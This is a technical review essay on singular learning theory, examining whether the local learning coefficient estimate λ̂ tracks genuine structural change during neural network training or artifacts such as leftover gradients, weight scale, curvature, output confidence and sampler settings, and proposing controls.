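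The derivation also needs large batches, a small learning rate and an approximate steady state. It treats the noise as equally strong in every direction, although the paper takes the noise to be roughly proportional to the Hessian, and therefore almost absent in degenerate directions. The proof shows that the error of this approximation becomes small as the learning rate falls, but the noise shrinks at the same rate, so it remains just as uneven. The theory also assumes that λ is constant within the region. It describes how SGD spreads out between transitions, but not when or why a transition happens. It also doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which developers commonly use for language models.

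A commenter on *My impression of singular learning theory* could see why SGD would tend toward broad basins but saw no mechanism that would attract it to singular points. The theorem in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* addresses this doubt, since it concerns movement between regions with different values of λ.

The loss x⁴y², which is zero on both axes, gives a simple example of the mechanism. Away from the origin, the loss rises quadratically from the x-axis, so λ is 1/2 there. It rises as a fourth power from the y-axis, so λ is 1/4 there. Suppose a noisy learner starts on the x-axis at x = 1. The valley along this axis gets wider toward the origin because the factor x⁴ shrinks. Noise keeps pushing the learner up the sides of the valley, where the downhill direction points partly toward the origin. With noise of a standard size, the average pull toward the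 origin is 2/x, so it doubles whenever the distance halves.

As the noise becomes weak compared with the gradient, the learner reaches the origin and then stays on the y-axis, where λ is lower. The theorem generalizes this result to any analytic loss. It divides the zero-loss set into parts according to λ and its multiplicity, and gives a candidate for the limiting motion on each part. The motion can leave one part only for a more singular one.

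This is a real mechanism, and it doesn't require the learner to compute a posterior. But the proof is incomplete. It doesn't show that the learner's path converges to the limiting motion, and it doesn't join the motions on the different parts into one process. The proof also assumes equal noise in every direction. SGLD adds such noise, but SGD's noise comes from differences between examples. With a squared-error loss, a network that fits every example exactly has a zero gradient on every batch, so plain SGD has no noise there and stops.

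The theorem also concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's λ comes from the loss over the true distribution. Connecting the two is an open problem. The theorem describes a learner that moves toward lower λ among solutions with equal loss, so it is more relevant to grokking than to the toy model of superposition, where λ rose as the loss fell.

### What depends on the link

People's views on SGD don't match their views on singular learning theory as a whole. Skalse, a critic of the theory, thinks SGD is close enough to Bayesian sampling for many purposes. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021), which Skalse co-wrote, compared how often SGD arrives at a given function with that function's posterior probability, and found a strong correlation. But two networks that produce the same outputs by different mechanisms count as one function, so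 the result doesn't show that the correlation also holds for mechanisms.

Vaintrob, who uses the estimator, thinks that people underrate the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. In a 2023 comment on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Vaintrob argued that this difference is needed to explain why networks able to learn modular addition sometimes memorise the answers instead. Vaintrob also thought then that realistic sample sizes were large enough to reveal approximate singularities, a view that Vaintrob's later work rejects. Vaintrob's thermodynamic reading doesn't remove the difference, because *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* also starts from Bayesian learning, though it allows for a different temperature.

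Pepin Lehalleur, a proponent, agrees that training isn't the global Bayesian process in Watanabe's theory and says nobody has claimed it is, except for toy models. That is a fair description of what proponents assert, but their argument that training might end while a misaligned shortcut is still favoured relies on the hypothesis that a network at training step t resembles a Bayesian posterior at some sample size n.

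Measuring the local geometry doesn't depend on that hypothesis, because λ̂ and the refined LLCs describe the landscape around a checkpoint however training reached it. In the toy model of superposition, λ̂ rose at all eight kinds of transition, so it detected even the two for which Chen and colleagues could not establish a Bayesian antecedent.

The choice of inverse temperature, nβ, sets the scale at which λ̂ measures the loss landscape. In a Bayesian analysis n is the number of examples, but SGD's noise level depends on the batch size and learning rate. A researcher may therefore measure the landscape at a scale that had little influence on training. This doesn't make λ̂ wrong as a measurement, but it weakens the case that the measured geometry caused the parameters to change as they did.

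Explaining a transition requires that causal step. The best evidence for it would be to predict, from the loss and λ before a run, which solution SGD will reach and roughly when. Carroll and colleagues come closest to predicting the solution, but their account, which gets the broad pattern right, fails for large pools. Lakkapragada's experiments are the most direct attempt to predict the timing, and they did not produce a reliable relationship.

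## Whether the estimate means anything before training converges

Murfet defends λ̂ on the grounds that it measures the geometry around a checkpoint, however training got there. This defence is strongest at a local minimum. At most of the checkpoints that developmental interpretability studies, the loss is still falling, so there is no coefficient λ for λ̂ to approximate. The problem remains when training stops. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which measures the geometry around a language model before any fine-tuning, notes that even this model is not at a minimum of its next-token loss.

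### The effect of a leftover gradient

Take one parameter w with loss aw², which is lowest at w = 0. Training is still on its way down and has reached a checkpoint whose loss is e above the minimum. If the localisation is weak, the sampler drifts away from the checkpoint and settles into a Gaussian around the minimum, where the average loss is 1/(2nβ). The estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from this average, so it returns

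λ̂ = nβ × (1/(2nβ) − e) = 1/2 − nβe

With nβ = 100, a checkpoint whose loss is 0.002 above the minimum gives λ̂ = 0.3, and one 0.01 above it gives λ̂ = −0.5. The coefficient at the minimum is 1/2 in both cases. As training moves from the second checkpoint to the minimum, λ̂ rises from −0.5 to 0.5 although the loss landscape hasn't changed. A plot would show the loss falling while the estimated complexity rises, which is the pattern the free energy formula predicts for a transition to a more complex solution.

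More data makes the error larger. At a checkpoint with an excess loss of 0.002, raising nβ from 100 to 1,000 changes the estimate from 0.3 to −1.5. Watanabe's theorem concerns the limit of infinite n, and in that limit the estimate at this checkpoint goes to minus infinity.

### Negative estimates and stronger localisation

A negative λ̂ is an obvious warning sign, since a volume exponent can't be negative. Lau and colleagues say that negative values can appear when the checkpoint is not near a minimum, and even at a minimum if the sampler moves to a point with lower loss. In their ResNet18 experiments, they removed negative and divergent estimates by hand. They report that these were rare and that removing them widened the error bars without changing the curves.

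Removing negative values only catches the worst cases. ResNet18's training set has 50,000 images, so nβ is about 4,600 at the chosen β. If the sampler finds a loss 0.01 below the checkpoint's, the estimate drops by 46, and an estimate that should have been 200 becomes 154, which looks normal. The toy model of superposition, whose exact coefficients are known, gives another example. With 1,000 examples, a sampler that started at a pentagon and escaped to a hexagon would return about 5.5, while the pentagon's coefficient is 7.

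The usual remedy is a stronger pull toward the checkpoint. To see what it does, add a second parameter, so that the loss is 50x² + 0.05y². The loss is steep in x and shallow in y, and λ is 1 at the minimum. Suppose training has already brought x to its best value but y still accounts for an excess loss of 0.01. With nβ = 100, an exact calculation gives these estimates:

| Localisation strength γ | λ̂ at the checkpoint | λ̂ at the minimum |
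|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At γ = 1,000, finishing the descent changes the estimate by only 0.02. The pull toward the checkpoint keeps the sampler from moving along y, so the leftover gradient hardly matters, but y also no longer contributes to λ̂. At γ = 100,000, x contributes almost nothing either. The samples then follow the Gaussian prior around the checkpoint, and the loss barely affects them. The estimate becomes roughly the Hessian's trace multiplied by nβ/(2γ), which measures ordinary curvature.

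Stronger localisation therefore helps when the unfinished part of training lies in shallow directions and the structure of interest lies in steep ones, but not when both lie in the same direction. In the one-parameter example, increasing γ shrinks the error and the quantity of interest together, and an estimate that starts at −0.5 stays negative at every γ.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend the smallest γ that keeps the sampler from escaping to better solutions. For a two-layer language model they used γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7. Under their definition of the sampled distribution, a quadratic direction then loses more than half its contribution to the estimate if its second derivative is below about 4.6. For a transformer trained on in-context linear regression they used γ = 13.3 and nβ = 66.7, which lowers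 that threshold to 0.2. Directions with second derivatives well below these thresholds add little to the estimate, whether they are degenerate or only shallow.

### Tests against known coefficients

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks. It stayed accurate at minima found by SGD, so it tolerates the small errors SGD leaves behind. But they ran SGD for 50,000 steps on noise-free data, so these networks were much closer to a minimum than a typical checkpoint from the middle of training.

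In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that computes gradients on the full dataset and corrects its own numerical errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two samplers gave almost identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, which supports using small batches. They ran both samplers at the parameters that had generated the data, which are again an exact minimum.

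They also acknowledge that the deep linear tests estimated λ at randomly chosen best parameter settings, whereas Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, which is the smallest λ among all such settings. The two can differ. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two 2 × 2 matrices in turn, and the correct output is always zero. Then λ is 2 if one matrix is zero and the other is invertible, but 3/2 if both have rank one and their product is zero. The formula gives 3/2 for the whole network, which is only a lower bound on λ at the first setting.

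In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) fixed this by generating parameter settings whose own coefficients they could compute. Some were the most degenerate minima, in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Others were arbitrary minima, where the calculation takes so much computation that they stopped at networks of about 10,000 parameters. They compared five samplers. Each could reach an average error near zero at some step size, but plain SGLD often diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size to each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly. It also fails visibly when the step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number.

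Plain SGLD's estimates were too low at the most degenerate minima and accurate elsewhere. RMSProp-SGLD's estimates were too high at the less degenerate minima. Either bias would exaggerate the change in λ̂ when a network moves between more and less degenerate minima, even if the direction of the change is right.

This benchmark is good evidence that SGLD can explore a degenerate neighbourhood, which theory doesn't guarantee. Existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer exceed it. Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover their experiments either, because the Gaussian pull doesn't confine the sampler to a bounded region. But the benchmark's known answers are all for exact minima, so it doesn't directly test the estimate at checkpoints far from a minimum.

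Even at minima, the exact local learning coefficient is known for few kinds of network, such as deep linear networks and some networks with one hidden layer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) covers more activation functions, but in general it gives only upper bounds, and it assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly.

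Kurumadani explains the bound as a shopping problem. For Vaintrob's network of 128 tanh units that learns to output zero, the budget is 128, the number of input weights. One item is for sale at each of the prices 1, 3, 5 and so on, which are the orders of the nonzero terms in the power series of tanh. The first 11 items cost 121, and the remaining 7 buys 7/23 of the next. The bound is half the number of items bought, 5.65, which matches the exact coefficient. With two or more inputs, the bound can be higher than the true value.

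### Estimates along real training runs

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints violate the conditions under which λ is defined. They defend estimating λ anyway because Chen and colleagues had obtained sensible values throughout training in the toy model of superposition, and their own estimates were stable with enough localisation. They call explaining this an open problem, but suggest that the estimator might be measuring the coefficient of some other loss, for which the checkpoint is a critical point. Chen and Murfet's effective loss is one candidate.

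Stability doesn't show that an estimate is accurate, because a biased estimate can be perfectly repeatable, as −0.5 is in the one-parameter example. Hoogland and colleagues also reset the random seed at every checkpoint, so the sampler uses the same noise and batches each time. This smooths the curve without changing its overall shape. In the regression transformer, estimates from different seeds had an average standard deviation of 4.2, which is small compared with the largest changes during training. So the changes are repeatable, but they could still come partly from the leftover gradient.

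One can check this with the figures they report. λ̂ is nβ times the gap between the average sampled loss and the checkpoint's loss, so the changes in λ̂ and in the checkpoint's loss together give the change in the average sampled loss. Hoogland and colleagues divide the regression transformer's training into five stages:

| Stage | Change in checkpoint's loss | Change in λ̂ | Implied change in average sampled loss |
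|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.32 | +21.4 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −2.21 | +149 | +0.02 |
| 3 | −0.07 | −12.3 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −0.05 | −44.1 | −0.71 |
| 5 | −0.029 | +3.56 | +0.02 |

The last column is approximate because the reported losses come from a test set and the sampler uses different data. Even so, the average sampled loss hardly changed over the first two stages, while the checkpoint's loss fell by about 2.5 in total. The rise in λ̂ is therefore almost exactly nβ times the fall in the checkpoint's loss.

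Plain descent in a fixed landscape would produce these figures if the pull were weak, and so would a sampler that moves far enough from each checkpoint to lose what the network has just learned. A real increase in complexity could also produce them. The λ̂ curve isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because in these two stages it adds almost no information to the loss curve. The language model had one similar stage, its fourth, in which the loss fell by 0.40 and λ̂ rose by 8.62.

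The third and fourth stages of the regression run are much better evidence. The checkpoint's loss barely changed, while the average loss of the sampled parameters fell by 0.25 and then 0.71, so the sampler's perturbations were raising the loss less than before. A leftover gradient can't explain this, because finishing a descent raises λ̂, and here λ̂ fell by 56. Other changes in the network, such as in the scale of its weights, still could.

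Another way to reduce the problem is to compare estimates only where training has levelled off. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that learns to reach a goal on a grid. The paper extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible expected reward. The agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left corner, where the goal often was, and finally went straight to the goal wherever it was. Across 25 runs, λ̂ averaged 28 on the first plateau, 126 on the second and 329 on the third, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85.

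These differences are hard to attribute to one unlucky checkpoint. But Elliott and colleagues say that it makes sense to read λ̂ as an approximation to λ near a local minimum, and a plateau can also be a saddle, from which the sampler may descend. On the last plateau, λ̂ slowly declined in every run while the agent's behaviour and regret hardly changed. As in the regression transformer, such a decline is better evidence of a change in geometry than a rise that accompanies better performance.

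### A Bayesian model for each checkpoint

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, give each checkpoint its own local Bayesian model instead of treating the checkpoint as an approximate minimum. The model's prior is the Gaussian around the checkpoint, and its posterior is the distribution that the estimator already samples. They study the network through averages over this posterior.

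These averages are well defined at any checkpoint. An average's response to a small shift in the data is, up to a small correction, the negative of a covariance that one can estimate from the same samples. This relation holds even if the checkpoint isn't at a minimum of the loss, so the approach suits susceptibilities particularly well.

Hitchcock and colleagues also used it to make a prediction. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 16 × 16 grids in which occupied sites connect the bottom to the top. A parameter h sets the density of occupied sites. They measured the part of the susceptibility that comes from sites that must be occupied for a connection to exist. At every checkpoint it was positive and decreased with h, which they took to mean that sparser grids make the connection rule easier to learn. When they retrained the network on sparser grids, it learned the rule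 faster. This is a useful test because it links averages taken in the middle of training to the outcome of an intervention. However, one might have guessed the result without the measurement, since a sparse grid has fewer alternative paths and so more sites that must be occupied.

Centring the prior on the checkpoint loses most of the connection to Watanabe's theorem. In Bayesian statistics one chooses the prior before seeing the data, but here training has used the data to choose the prior's centre. If this prior stays fixed as n grows, the posterior moves away from the checkpoint to the parameters with the lowest available loss, and the theorem then describes the geometry there. Different checkpoints also have different priors, so their free energies don't show how a single posterior would divide its weight between them. Hitchcock and colleagues cite the deep linear tests as validation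 of the approach, but those tests were run at minima, where these difficulties don't arise.

### Measuring divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions

The other reinterpretation changes the loss. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* replaces the data loss with

L_self(w) = average over inputs of KL(predictions at w* ‖ predictions at w)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since this is never negative and is zero at the checkpoint w*, the checkpoint is an exact global minimum by construction, however badly it performs. There is no leftover gradient, and no sampled parameter can have a lower loss. In the one-parameter example, an analogous loss based on squared distance from the checkpoint's output would give an estimate of 1/2 throughout the descent.

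*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already proposed the same idea under the name "behavioural loss", which measures how far the network's outputs on the training inputs move from the original ones. It notes that the coefficient for this loss is at least as high as the one for the training loss. Different parameters can give the same average training loss because better predictions on some inputs offset worse ones on others, but they have zero behavioural loss only if every output on those inputs stays the same. This is an advantage for interpretability, because different functions no longer count as equivalent when they merely score equally well.

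The self-divergence loss restores some of the theory's conditions. It describes a learner whose training answers come from the checkpoint itself, so the checkpoint's parameters reproduce the true distribution exactly. But this loss is no longer connected to the actual training data. Every checkpoint has zero loss when measured against itself, so there is no difference in loss to weigh against a difference in λ, and the free energy formula can't predict when a learner would move from one solution to another.

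There is also a less obvious cost. In a network with smooth activations, the exact coefficient of the self-divergence loss is the same at almost every parameter setting. It can differ only where the Fisher information has less than its maximum rank, and training would not ordinarily land exactly on such a setting. (ReLU networks can be an exception, because a neuron can stay dead across a whole region of parameter space.)

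A single unit a·tanh(bx) illustrates this. Suppose training raises a from 0.001 to 1 while b stays at 1. Both parameters affect the output throughout, so the exact coefficient is always 1. But at nβ = 1,000 with a weak pull, the estimate rises from about 1/2 to about 1, because changes in b hardly affect the output while a is tiny. The estimate therefore reflects a real change in how the parameters affect the output, even though the exact coefficient stays the same.

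## What else can change the estimate during training

The estimate for the tanh unit roughly doubled because one weight grew. Weights grow and shrink throughout training, predictions become more confident, and researchers sometimes change the data or the sampler's settings between checkpoints. Any of these can change λ̂ even when the network still performs the same computation.

### Weight scale and curvature

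Most of these effects reach the estimate through curvature. Suppose the loss near a minimum is a quadratic bowl, and take one direction in which it has second derivative μ, so that it rises as ½μw². The sampled w has variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so by the same calculation as for the loss w², the direction's contribution to λ̂ is

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

The estimate is the sum of the contributions from all directions. A direction contributes almost 1/2 if μ is far above γ/(nβ), 1/4 if the two are equal, and almost nothing if μ is far below it. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, derive the same formula for a single component of a language model and point out that it is half of an older quantity, David MacKay's effective number of well-determined parameters.

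The exact coefficient λ is the same for every positive μ. Hoogland and colleagues illustrate this with the loss aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃², which has λ = 3/2 for all positive a, b and c. The estimate does depend on a, b and c when the pull is strong. With nβ = γ, it is 1 if all three are 1, and 0.25 if all three are 0.1.

Rescaling the weights alone can change μ. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The network computes the same function at (1, 1) and (3, 1/3), and λ = 1/2 at both points because the loss is zero along the curve ab = 1 and rises quadratically on either side. But the curvature across the curve is a² + b², which is 2 at the first point and about 9.1 at the second. With nβ = γ, the estimates are about 0.33 and 0.45. If a network had a thousand independent pairs of this kind and all moved from the first point to the second,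 λ̂ would rise from about 333 to 451 without any change in the outputs.

A weaker pull nearly removes the problem here. When nβ is a hundred times γ, the estimates at the two points differ by only about 0.002. In a large network, though, curvatures usually span many orders of magnitude, so some directions are likely to lie near the threshold wherever it is. A weaker pull also makes it easier for the sampler to escape.

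Furman and Lau rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and λ̂ stayed the same up to sampling error. However, they set the sampler's preconditioner by hand to match the rescaling, because plain SGLD would have needed impractically small steps. The estimate can therefore be invariant when the sampler compensates for rescaling, but nobody knows how the layers have been rescaled during training, so ordinary estimates along a training run may not be invariant.

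The size of the sampler's movements also causes problems in larger models. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD with standard localisation moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull toward the trained weights strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the pull. They therefore sampled inside an explicit region where the predictions stay nearly the same, and measured each movement relative to the typical size of the weights in that part of the network. In such relative units the curvature is 2 at both (1, 1) and (3, 1/3), so the two estimates agree.

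### Output confidence

Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers and its log-odds are swx. The input x is 1 or −1, w is a weight equal to 1, and s is a scale that a later layer applies. A larger s makes the classifier more confident but never changes which answer it prefers. Let p be the probability of the preferred answer. With the self-divergence loss, the curvature in w is s²p(1 − p). The quadratic formula, with nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1,000, gives these values:

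| Scale s | Probability of preferred answer | Curvature in w | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 0.02 |

The exact coefficient is 1/2 in every row. The estimate first rises because s magnifies the effect of w on the log-odds. It then falls because small changes in the log-odds barely change a probability that is already close to 1. Growing confidence can therefore look like rising complexity at first and simplification later.

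### Learning rate, batch size and regularisation

The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum training can settle in. Full-batch gradient descent with step size η is stable only where the largest curvature is below 2/η, and training tends to drive the curvature up to that limit. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) tracked the curvature in 508 small networks trained with added noise, for which the limit was 20. Their training accuracy collapsed 946 times over 5,000 steps. In 77 per cent of these collapses, the curvature had risen above 20 during the preceding 60 steps. An estimate taken then would reflect the sharpening, whether or not the network was learning anything new.

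In the rescaling example, a step size of 0.5 limits stable curvature to 4, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (3, 1/3). Lowering the step size to 0.1 raises the limit to 20, which makes both points stable. Learning-rate decay can therefore let curvature and λ̂ increase together while the function stays the same. It also lets a noisy optimiser settle at a lower loss, which raises λ̂ by shrinking the leftover-gradient effect.

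Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments fit this account, although the researchers interpret the results differently. They trained the image classifier while varying one setting at a time: the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024, and the momentum from 0 to 0.9. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered λ̂ and raised test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not be used to tell the settings apart. In separate runs, a stronger L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, also lowered λ̂. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and concluded that these settings steer training toward simpler networks.

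That may be right, but flatter minima with the same λ could produce the same curves, and the short sampling runs make this harder to rule out. In the learning-rate experiments, each run took 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷ with γ = 1. For a quadratic direction and a pull this weak, the contribution after T steps of size ε is approximately

½ · (1 − exp(−ε · nβ · μ · T))

With nβ at about 4,600, the product ε · nβ · T is about 2.8. A direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.47 by the end of the run, but one with curvature 0.1 contributes only 0.12, because the samples haven't had time to spread out along it. The length of the run therefore sets a curvature threshold, much as γ does in the first formula. If a higher learning rate reduced the curvature of many directions from 1 to 0.1, their total contribution would fall to about a quarter while λ stayed the same.

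The L2 penalty can affect the estimate in two other ways. First, it favours small weights, so in the rescaling example it moves the network from (3, 1/3) toward (1, 1) and lowers λ̂ from 0.45 toward 0.33. Second, training with a penalty stops where the gradient of the loss balances that of the penalty, but Lau and colleagues sampled with the loss alone. The trained network was therefore not at a minimum of the loss used for sampling, and a stronger penalty would usually leave it further from a minimum.

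The choice of optimiser can also change the estimate. Lau and colleagues compared SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to minimise a local free energy, on a network with 1.9 million parameters that classified handwritten digits. Over 80 runs, entropy-SGD gave lower estimates on average, as they had predicted. This is evidence that λ̂ responds to the geometry it is meant to measure, but the experiment did not examine what the networks computed. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, networks trained with SGD and with AdamW had the same order of degeneracy in their dead directions, but their restricted coefficients differed thirtyfold. One network was dense and trained without weight decay, while the other was compressed, so the optimiser may not have caused the difference.

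Training settings can also change what a network learns. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports that λ̂ trajectories correlate with how severely a network groks under different hyperparameters. In such cases, the setting may have changed λ̂ by changing the solution, and only studying the solution directly can show whether it did or whether only the curvature changed.

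### The evaluation data

λ̂ depends on the data used to compute the loss, so it can change even when the network does not. Suppose a weight affects the output on only a share q of the inputs and has curvature 1 on those, so its curvature on the whole dataset is q. With nβ = 100 and γ = 10, the weight contributes 0.42 to λ̂ if q is 0.5 and 0.17 if q is 0.05. Developers often change the mixture of text partway through training a language model. If the evaluation data change at the same time, λ̂ can jump between two identical checkpoints.

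*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) showed a related effect with data lying on a plane that had a single bump. In theory, the coefficient in this setup depends only on whether the surface is exactly flat. With a wide bump, λ̂ rose smoothly as the bump grew taller, and at a height of about 0.1 it passed the bound for a flat surface. With a narrow bump, most data points lay on the flat part, and λ̂ stayed near that bound until the height reached 1. The estimate therefore depended on how many data points lay on the curved part, as well as on whether the surface was curved at all.

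Wang and colleagues deliberately use the estimate's dependence on the evaluation data in their refined LLCs. But every point on a curve over training has to use the same evaluation data. If the training mixture changes, a separate curve for each kind of text is easier to interpret than one curve that follows the mixture.

### Sampler settings

It is less clear whether the sampler's settings should also stay the same. Hoogland and colleagues chose theirs by a grid search at the final checkpoint and then checked them on some earlier ones, because settings that work late in training can make the sampler diverge at earlier checkpoints. Retuning at every checkpoint would avoid that, but it would also change the quantity being measured. They used γ = 300 for a one-layer language model and γ = 100 for a two-layer one, both with nβ = 21.7. By the quadratic formula, a direction with curvature 10 contributes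 0.21 when γ = 300 and 0.34 when γ = 100. Changing γ from 300 to 100 between two checkpoints of one model would therefore raise that direction's contribution by about 60 per cent, even if its curvature stayed the same.

For some directions, no setting works well. *Measuring Dead Directions* got stable estimates for a whole network and for one of its blocks, but negative estimates for a single dead unit. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the pull overwhelmed the very small curvatures of the directions under study, so the absolute value of the estimate could not distinguish a regular minimum from a singular one.

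Noise from small batches can reverse the apparent trend when researchers estimate the learning coefficient from the variance of the sampled loss instead of its average. This variance, multiplied by (nβ)², has the same limit as λ̂ and doesn't require the checkpoint's own loss. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, corrected for this noise by evaluating several batches at each sampled parameter setting and subtracting the variation among them. In five networks trained on handwritten digits, the uncorrected value fell between epochs 40 and 100, while the corrected value fell until partway through training and then rose. At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance. Cai repeated the measurement at four localisation strengths, and the corrected value fell early and rose late in 19 of the 20 combinations of run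 and strength.

Batch noise affects the usual λ̂ less, because the noise tends to cancel in an average but adds to a variance. Averaging does not help with the other effects in this section, because they change the distribution being sampled.

### A test on toy models of superposition

In 2026 a researcher described an informal test in a forum post, using a version of the toy model of superposition. The researcher looked for a late jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2.00, as the network came to use both hidden dimensions fully. Only about a quarter of the 20 networks, trained with identical settings but different seeds, showed a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, λ̂ was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen moments of the same run.

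The researcher then varied the sparsity of the inputs. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps two features, one for each dimension, and has no superposition and no late jump. The drift in λ̂ over training was still about three times as large as at the standard sparsity of 0.7, although it should have been small if it reflected that transition. The researcher concludes that general changes during training dominate the drift, and that λ̂ is useful only alongside other measurements, such as effective rank.

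This is one informal study of a tiny network. The network still learns two features in the setting without superposition, and λ̂ should change when it does. Changing the sparsity also changes the evaluation data. If sparsity is the probability that an input is zero, as in Anthropic's original model, each input is active 70 per cent of the time at the lower sparsity and 30 per cent at the higher. The loss then has roughly 2.3 times the curvature at the lower sparsity. With a strong pull, that alone could account for much of the threefold difference.

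The runs with a clean jump suggest that λ̂ does respond to new structure, and the test doesn't show otherwise. It does show that the sizes of drifts can't be compared between settings without further checks. A single run can also mislead, since most of these networks never made the transition that a textbook example would show.

### Replies from proponents

Hoogland and colleagues had already addressed some of these concerns in their study of two small transformers. To test whether λ̂ merely follows curvature, they also measured the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in the regression transformer. Only one of the four stage boundaries visible in λ̂ was also visible in these measurements. The curvature and λ̂ rose together until about step 20,000, when the curvature began to fall while λ̂ kept rising. At about step 120,000, the curvature began to rise again while λ̂ was still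 falling.

So λ̂ was not simply following total or maximum curvature, but it could still have depended on curvature alone, because the quadratic formula weights steep and shallow directions differently. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 100 and 0.1, which then change to 50 and 5. The trace falls from about 100 to 55. With nβ = γ, λ̂ rises from 0.54 to 0.91, although the loss is exactly quadratic throughout. To rule out curvature as the only explanation, researchers need to compare λ̂ with the whole spectrum of curvatures. Ji and colleagues do this by evaluating the quadratic approximation, calculated from the Fisher matrix, on the same samples as the real loss, so any difference between the two estimates comes from something other than curvature.

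Hoogland and colleagues also trained five copies of each transformer with different seeds. The first four stages appeared in every language model, and all five stages appeared in every regression transformer. These larger networks were much more consistent than the toy models in the forum test. Repetition rules out an accident of one run, but it doesn't rule out steady weight growth or a fixed training schedule, since both would also recur with every seed.

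Their checks on the sampler are reassuring over the settings they tested, since estimates barely depended on batch size and settled to a constant once the pool of sampling data was large enough. They also plotted the weight norm beside λ̂, so readers can see when the two change together, and they suspect that collapsing layer-normalisation weights explain part of the later fall in λ̂. An experiment is needed to establish how much of the change in λ̂ is due to the weights.

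### Controls for a claim about new structure

Each alternative cause predicts something that researchers can test, usually with checkpoints they already have.

| Possible cause | Control | Result if this cause is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Weight scale | Rescale layers without changing the outputs, or measure movements relative to weight size | The change in λ̂ shrinks or disappears |
| Curvature | Evaluate the quadratic approximation on the same samples | It reproduces the change in λ̂ |
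| Output confidence | Rescale the outputs so that average confidence matches at the two checkpoints | The change shrinks or disappears |
| Learning-rate schedule | Branch the run and lower the learning rate at another step | The change moves with the schedule |
| Optimiser or regularisation | Keep the settings constant, or branch the run and change one of them | The change follows the setting |
| Evaluation data | Use one fixed dataset for every checkpoint | The change disappears |
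| Leftover gradient | Compare the estimates from the average and the variance of the loss | They move in opposite directions |
| Sampler settings | Repeat both checkpoints at several values of γ, nβ and run length | The change reverses or disappears |
| Chance | Repeat with several training seeds and sampler seeds | The change doesn't recur |

The curvature control differs from the others because a new mechanism can itself change the curvature. A match with the quadratic approximation therefore means that λ̂ provides no evidence beyond what the Fisher matrix already gives, but it doesn't rule out a new mechanism.

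The comparison of average and variance relies on a calculation by Cai. On a pure slope, the estimate from the average falls by (nβ)²/γ times the squared gradient, and the estimate from the variance rises by the same amount. When the curvature of a quadratic bowl increases, both estimates rise.

Researchers can also estimate λ from the temperature sweep without using the checkpoint's loss. The average of nL_n over the samples is roughly a constant plus λ/β, so plotting it against 1/β gives a line with slope λ. In finite samples the line bends because the effective coefficient varies with temperature. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) fits a parabola instead and takes its slope at β = 1/log n. If two checkpoints keep the same order across a range of temperatures and localisation strengths, their difference is unlikely to come from one choice of settings.

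A claim about a particular mechanism also needs a comparison in which that mechanism doesn't form. To link a rise in λ̂ to induction, researchers could train the same architecture on the same schedule, using text without the repetition that induction exploits. They could then estimate λ̂ for both models with the self-divergence loss on one common dataset, so that the difference in training data doesn't enter the estimate directly. If λ̂ rises by the same amount at the same step in both, induction isn't needed to explain the rise. Within a single model, they could similarly compare the candidate component with all the others, since Ji and colleagues found a trend shared across all of Pythia-1B.

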